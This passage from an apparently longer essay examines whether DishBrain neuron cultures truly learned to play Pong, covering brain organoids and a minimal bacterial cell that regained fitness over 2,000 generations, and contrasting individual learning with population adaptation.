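This gives an average improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations of the change for the human cells and 0.6 for the mouse cells. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 81% of the human sessions and 73% of the mouse sessions showed some improvement. The tendency to improve was clear, but the cultures did not become good at the game. Even late in the session, the human cultures did not have significantly more long rallies, defined as more than three hits, than the empty chips.

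The result is also less certain than its p-values suggest. The sessions came from only 11 human and nine mouse cultures, and the p-value for the human cells matches a test that treats all 138 sessions as independent. Repeated sessions from one culture should not count as separate cultures, just as 500 answers from GPT-4 should not count as 500 individuals. Averaging the sessions from each culture before testing would avoid this problem.

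The empty chips were an important control because the electrodes can pick up the researchers' own pulses. In pilot work, the software meant to filter out these pulses was unreliable. Kagan and colleagues replaced it with a program that ignored the motor regions whenever the system sent a pulse. If pulses had still got through and moved the paddle, the effect should have appeared with the empty chips too.

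### Whether the feedback taught them

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. In one condition, silence replaced both the random stimulation and the regular burst. In another, the cultures still received signals about the ball, but a missed ball bounced off the back wall and play continued. Only the cultures with full feedback improved significantly during a session, but those with silent feedback did better in the later period than those with no feedback. Information about the ball was evidently not enough for the cultures to improve, and what happened after a hit or a miss also mattered.

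It is less clear that the cultures were acting to avoid surprises. Kagan and colleagues also mention a more mechanical explanation, in which regular bursts stabilise the connections between neurons and random stimulation disrupts them. A culture would then tend to keep activity that led to a hit and lose activity that led to a miss, without predicting anything. Their measure of disorder in the cells' firing rose after random stimulation, as the theory predicted, but also after silence. They call their evidence for the theory supportive but not conclusive.

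An older simulation, described in the 2025 review *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction*, also complicates the theory. Virtual neurons learned to steer towards a target area, but the network needed random background stimulation to stay stable. A network of neurons therefore does not always do better with less noise.

Kagan and colleagues suggest testing cultures with stimulation that does not depend on what they do. One way would be to record the signals a culture receives during its game and replay them to another culture. If the culture receiving the replay improved its paddle control as much as the one that played, the stimulation would have changed the cells without teaching them about their own actions. As a further standard for learning from consequences, Abramson and Levin propose that an organism be able to adjust an arbitrary response to get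 a result. To test DishBrain against this standard, an experimenter could swap the roles of the two motor regions halfway through a session. A culture that was learning from feedback should play worse for a while and then recover.

The cultures seemed to start learning from scratch at each session, and the researchers found no robust improvement over several days. They thought this unsurprising, since cells from the cortex do not specialise in long-term memory.

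### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which the paper defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, thirty researchers (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior" and defended scientists' negative reaction to it. An expert had already described the results, in a comment for the Science Media Centre, as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

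Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant the word to be deflationary. Work on the free energy principle gives many everyday words a technical meaning. "Surprise", for example, means how improbable a signal is, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They proposed that papers include glossaries. They also acknowledged leaving out earlier research the critics had identified, and agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debates.

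The critics were right to object to the word "sentience". The definition would arguably cover a heating controller that learns when a family gets home, and hardly anyone would call that sentient. Most readers take sentience to mean having feelings, which is also what Holyoak and others mean when they say that creativity requires it. Defining the term in a glossary does little to make the title less misleading. But the cultures did improve, whatever the improvement is called, and that is better evidence of learning than researchers have for biobots.

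### Organoids and computers with living neurons

Organoids are small, three-dimensional pieces of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Brain organoids can form more complicated connections than a flat layer of neurons, so they might learn more. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz that gives cortical organoids feedback on their activity and studies whether they learn from it. Robbins and colleagues published a paper from this line of work, *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*, in *Cell Reports* in 2026.

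"Goal-directed" could mean only that the tissue gets better at reaching a goal the experimenter chose. James's definition of intelligence also requires the tissue to find other ways of reaching that goal. An experimenter could test this in a control task by disconnecting the electrodes a trained organoid relied on and checking whether it recovered faster than an untrained organoid learned the task.

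In some impressive tasks, the tissue does not learn. In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (2025), researchers converted signals from a touch sensor into electrical pulses for organoids and decoded the responses. They cautioned that this was not a direct test of learning, because the organoids' activity did not affect the pulses they received next. Similarly, a bell sounds different depending on where someone strikes it, and software could learn to identify the spot from the sound without the bell learning anything.

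A change in the tissue's response is not necessarily learning either. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) examines how repeated stimulation depresses an organoid's response. The weaker response could be habituation or fatigue. General fatigue would be unlikely if the organoid still responded strongly to a different stimulus.

Researchers can now buy or rent equipment for such experiments. According to *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, sells the CL-1, a machine containing human neurons on an electrode chip, and also offers access over the internet. FinalSpark's Neuroplatform uses small spheres of human neurons. Shared equipment should help independent laboratories check the results, which matters because a company with a product to sell did much of the original work.

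A low score on these machines may depend as much on the signals sent to the cells as on the cells themselves. In DishBrain's pilot studies, cultures played better when the electrodes gave them more information about the ball. Researchers now study how best to translate a task into pulses, as in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026). The harnesses in ARC-AGI-3 raised a similar problem.

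The software can also be responsible for performance credited to the neurons. Cortical Labs later demonstrated neurons playing the shooting game Doom with the help of an AI system. The Cognitive Wonderland blog post *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* accepts that the cells seem to have learned something but says the AI might have played better without them. Training the AI for just as long with random signals in place of the cells' output would show whether the cells helped.

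The 2025 review also reports that, in one comparison, neurons learned faster than deep reinforcement learning, the method behind many game-playing programs, when training data were limited. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* makes a similar comparison using data from human and mouse DishBrain cultures. Such comparisons measure how much practice a system needs, not how well it can eventually play. Scientific American notes that Google DeepMind's programs mastered Pong years ago. The neurons also started with some advantages because evolution had shaped how they grow and connect, while a program usually starts with random settings.

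### A bacterium with 493 genes

The minimal cell began as *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a pathogenic bacterium. Scientists built a strain with a synthetic genome of 901 genes, then tried to remove every gene it could live without. The review *Trimming the genomic fat* explains that their first design, based on existing knowledge of the genes, did not produce a living cell. They had to disrupt genes throughout the genome to find out which ones mattered. Some were unnecessary for survival but important for growth.

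In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) started with a minimal cell that had 493 genes, the smallest genome of any organism that can grow in pure laboratory culture. They grew four populations of it alongside four of the 901-gene strain. Every day for 300 days, they moved 1% of each population to a fresh tube, where it grew back. Each regrowth took about 6.7 doublings, so the experiment covered about 2,000 generations.

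They measured fitness by growing each strain for a day in the same tube as a labelled reference strain. If N is the number of cells of the tested strain and C the number of reference cells, its fitness is:

W = ln(N at end / N at start) / ln(C at end / C at start)

On a scale where the original 901-gene strain scored 1, the minimal cell scored about 0.47. At that score, the minimal cell would multiply only about 3.7-fold in the time the original strain took to multiply 16-fold. After 2,000 generations, the minimal populations averaged 0.998, statistically indistinguishable from the original strain's starting score.

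The minimal cell caught up with the 901-gene ancestor, but apparently not with the 901-gene populations, which had also been evolving. Moger-Reischer and colleagues say that the minimal cell adapted 39% faster, which implies that those populations reached a relative fitness of about 1.38. The minimal cell's recovery also looks incomplete when measured by maximum growth rate. Removing the genes cut that rate by 57%, and evolution raised it by at most 68%, which would bring it back to only about 72% of the original (0.43 × 1.68). Fitness in a day of competition may also depend on other traits, such as how soon cells start growing after a transfer.

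### The mutations that restored fitness

The populations had plenty of mutations for selection to act on. Both strains had the highest mutation rate on record for any cellular organism, about three changes per 100 million DNA letters per generation. Moger-Reischer and colleagues estimate that a new mutation occurred at every letter of the genome more than 250 times during the experiment.

To find the mutations that had helped, the researchers looked for genes that had changed in at least two of the four populations. They then ran 100,000 simulations that placed the same number of mutations at random, to see how often chance alone would hit a gene that many times. This left 14 likely targets of selection in the minimal cell and 16 in the other strain. The two strains had mostly adapted through different genes, and about a quarter of the minimal cell's targets made proteins of unknown function.

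Genes for moving substances through the cell membrane were no more prominent in the minimal cell than in the other strain. The researchers had expected these genes to be especially important to the minimal cell, which must take in what it cannot make. Weak evidence suggested that genes for making fats, including membrane components, mattered more.

One gene, *ftsZ*, changed repeatedly in both strains. Its protein helps determine where a cell pinches in two. Several populations had acquired a mutation that cuts off the end of the protein, so the researchers edited one of these mutations into the ancestral cells of both strains. It raised fitness by 14% in the minimal cell and 25% in the other, but it made the minimal cell 19% narrower and the other cell 25% wider. The 14% gain explains only a small part of the minimal cell's recovery, so the rest must have come from other mutations.

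Selection can spread such a mutation quickly. Suppose that one minimal cell among 20 million acquires it. Its descendants double 1.14 times for every doubling of their neighbours, so their numbers relative to the others grow by a factor of 2^0.14 per generation. The time they need to make up half the population is:

log₂(20,000,000) / 0.14 ≈ 173 generations

That is about 26 days, if the first few mutants survive the daily transfers and no better mutant appears. None of the cells has to detect a problem or try anything.

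### An individual that learns and a population that adapts

The minimal cell meets the important test of originality better than most living systems in the debate, because no cell had lived with this genome before and its ancestors cannot have evolved a response to losing those particular genes. The researchers decided that fast growth in a warm, nutrient-rich tube would count as success, but they did not specify how the cells should achieve it and guessed wrongly about which genes would matter. The result was original and effective, which makes it a small laboratory example of what Currie and Turner call creativity without agency.

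DishBrain's solution was much more constrained. People chose the game, the signals, the feedback and the paddle's two possible movements. The culture supplied only a pattern of activity that moved the paddle at the right times. That pattern was new to the culture, so it had modest psychological novelty, but associative learning would be enough to explain it.

No single neuron played Pong, so the fact that no single bacterium solved the problem is not enough reason to dismiss the bacteria. The two systems differ in how their parts are connected. The neurons exchange signals, and their joint activity determines the paddle's next movement. Feedback on that movement then changes the same network. Whatever the culture had learned was in the connections, so a neuron taken from it could not play Pong. The bacteria did not need to coordinate, and a cell taken from an evolved population would still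 grow faster on its own.

The culture is a better candidate for an agent than the bacterial population, even though its solution was less original, because the same culture that made mistakes went on to improve. In the population, cells with harmful mutations left few descendants, and the improvement appeared in other cells' offspring. However, the bacteria kept their gains because these were in their DNA, whereas the neurons had to start again.

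### Novelty beyond the task and action for a future need

Neither experiment showed a system doing something valuable outside the task. A DishBrain culture could not invent another use for its paddle, because the software gave it nothing else to affect. A richer simulated world might contain several objects and more than one way to end the random stimulation. If a culture found a way the designers had not anticipated, and used it again after they moved the objects, it would show a kind of originality that Pong cannot reveal. The bacteria could change in many more ways, but the researchers measured success only by growth.

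One DishBrain video offers a hint of foresight. According to its caption, after a hit, the paddle often moved to where the ball would return, even before the ball had reached the far wall. A selected video is weak evidence, since a moving paddle will sometimes be in the right place by chance. Researchers could compare the paddle's early position with the ball's eventual position over thousands of rallies. They could also try to read the predicted position from the cells' activity and then alter that activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network. Even a positive result would show only prediction over a very short time, not preparation for a need that the culture did not yet have.

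Natural selection cannot prepare for such a need, because a mutation spreads according to its present effects. During the experiment, for example, the 901-gene populations lost several stretches of DNA, one more than 7,000 letters long, nearly all from genes they did not need in the tube. Some of those genes might have been useful if the researchers had later moved the bacteria to a harsher environment, but nothing in the tube favoured the cells that kept them.
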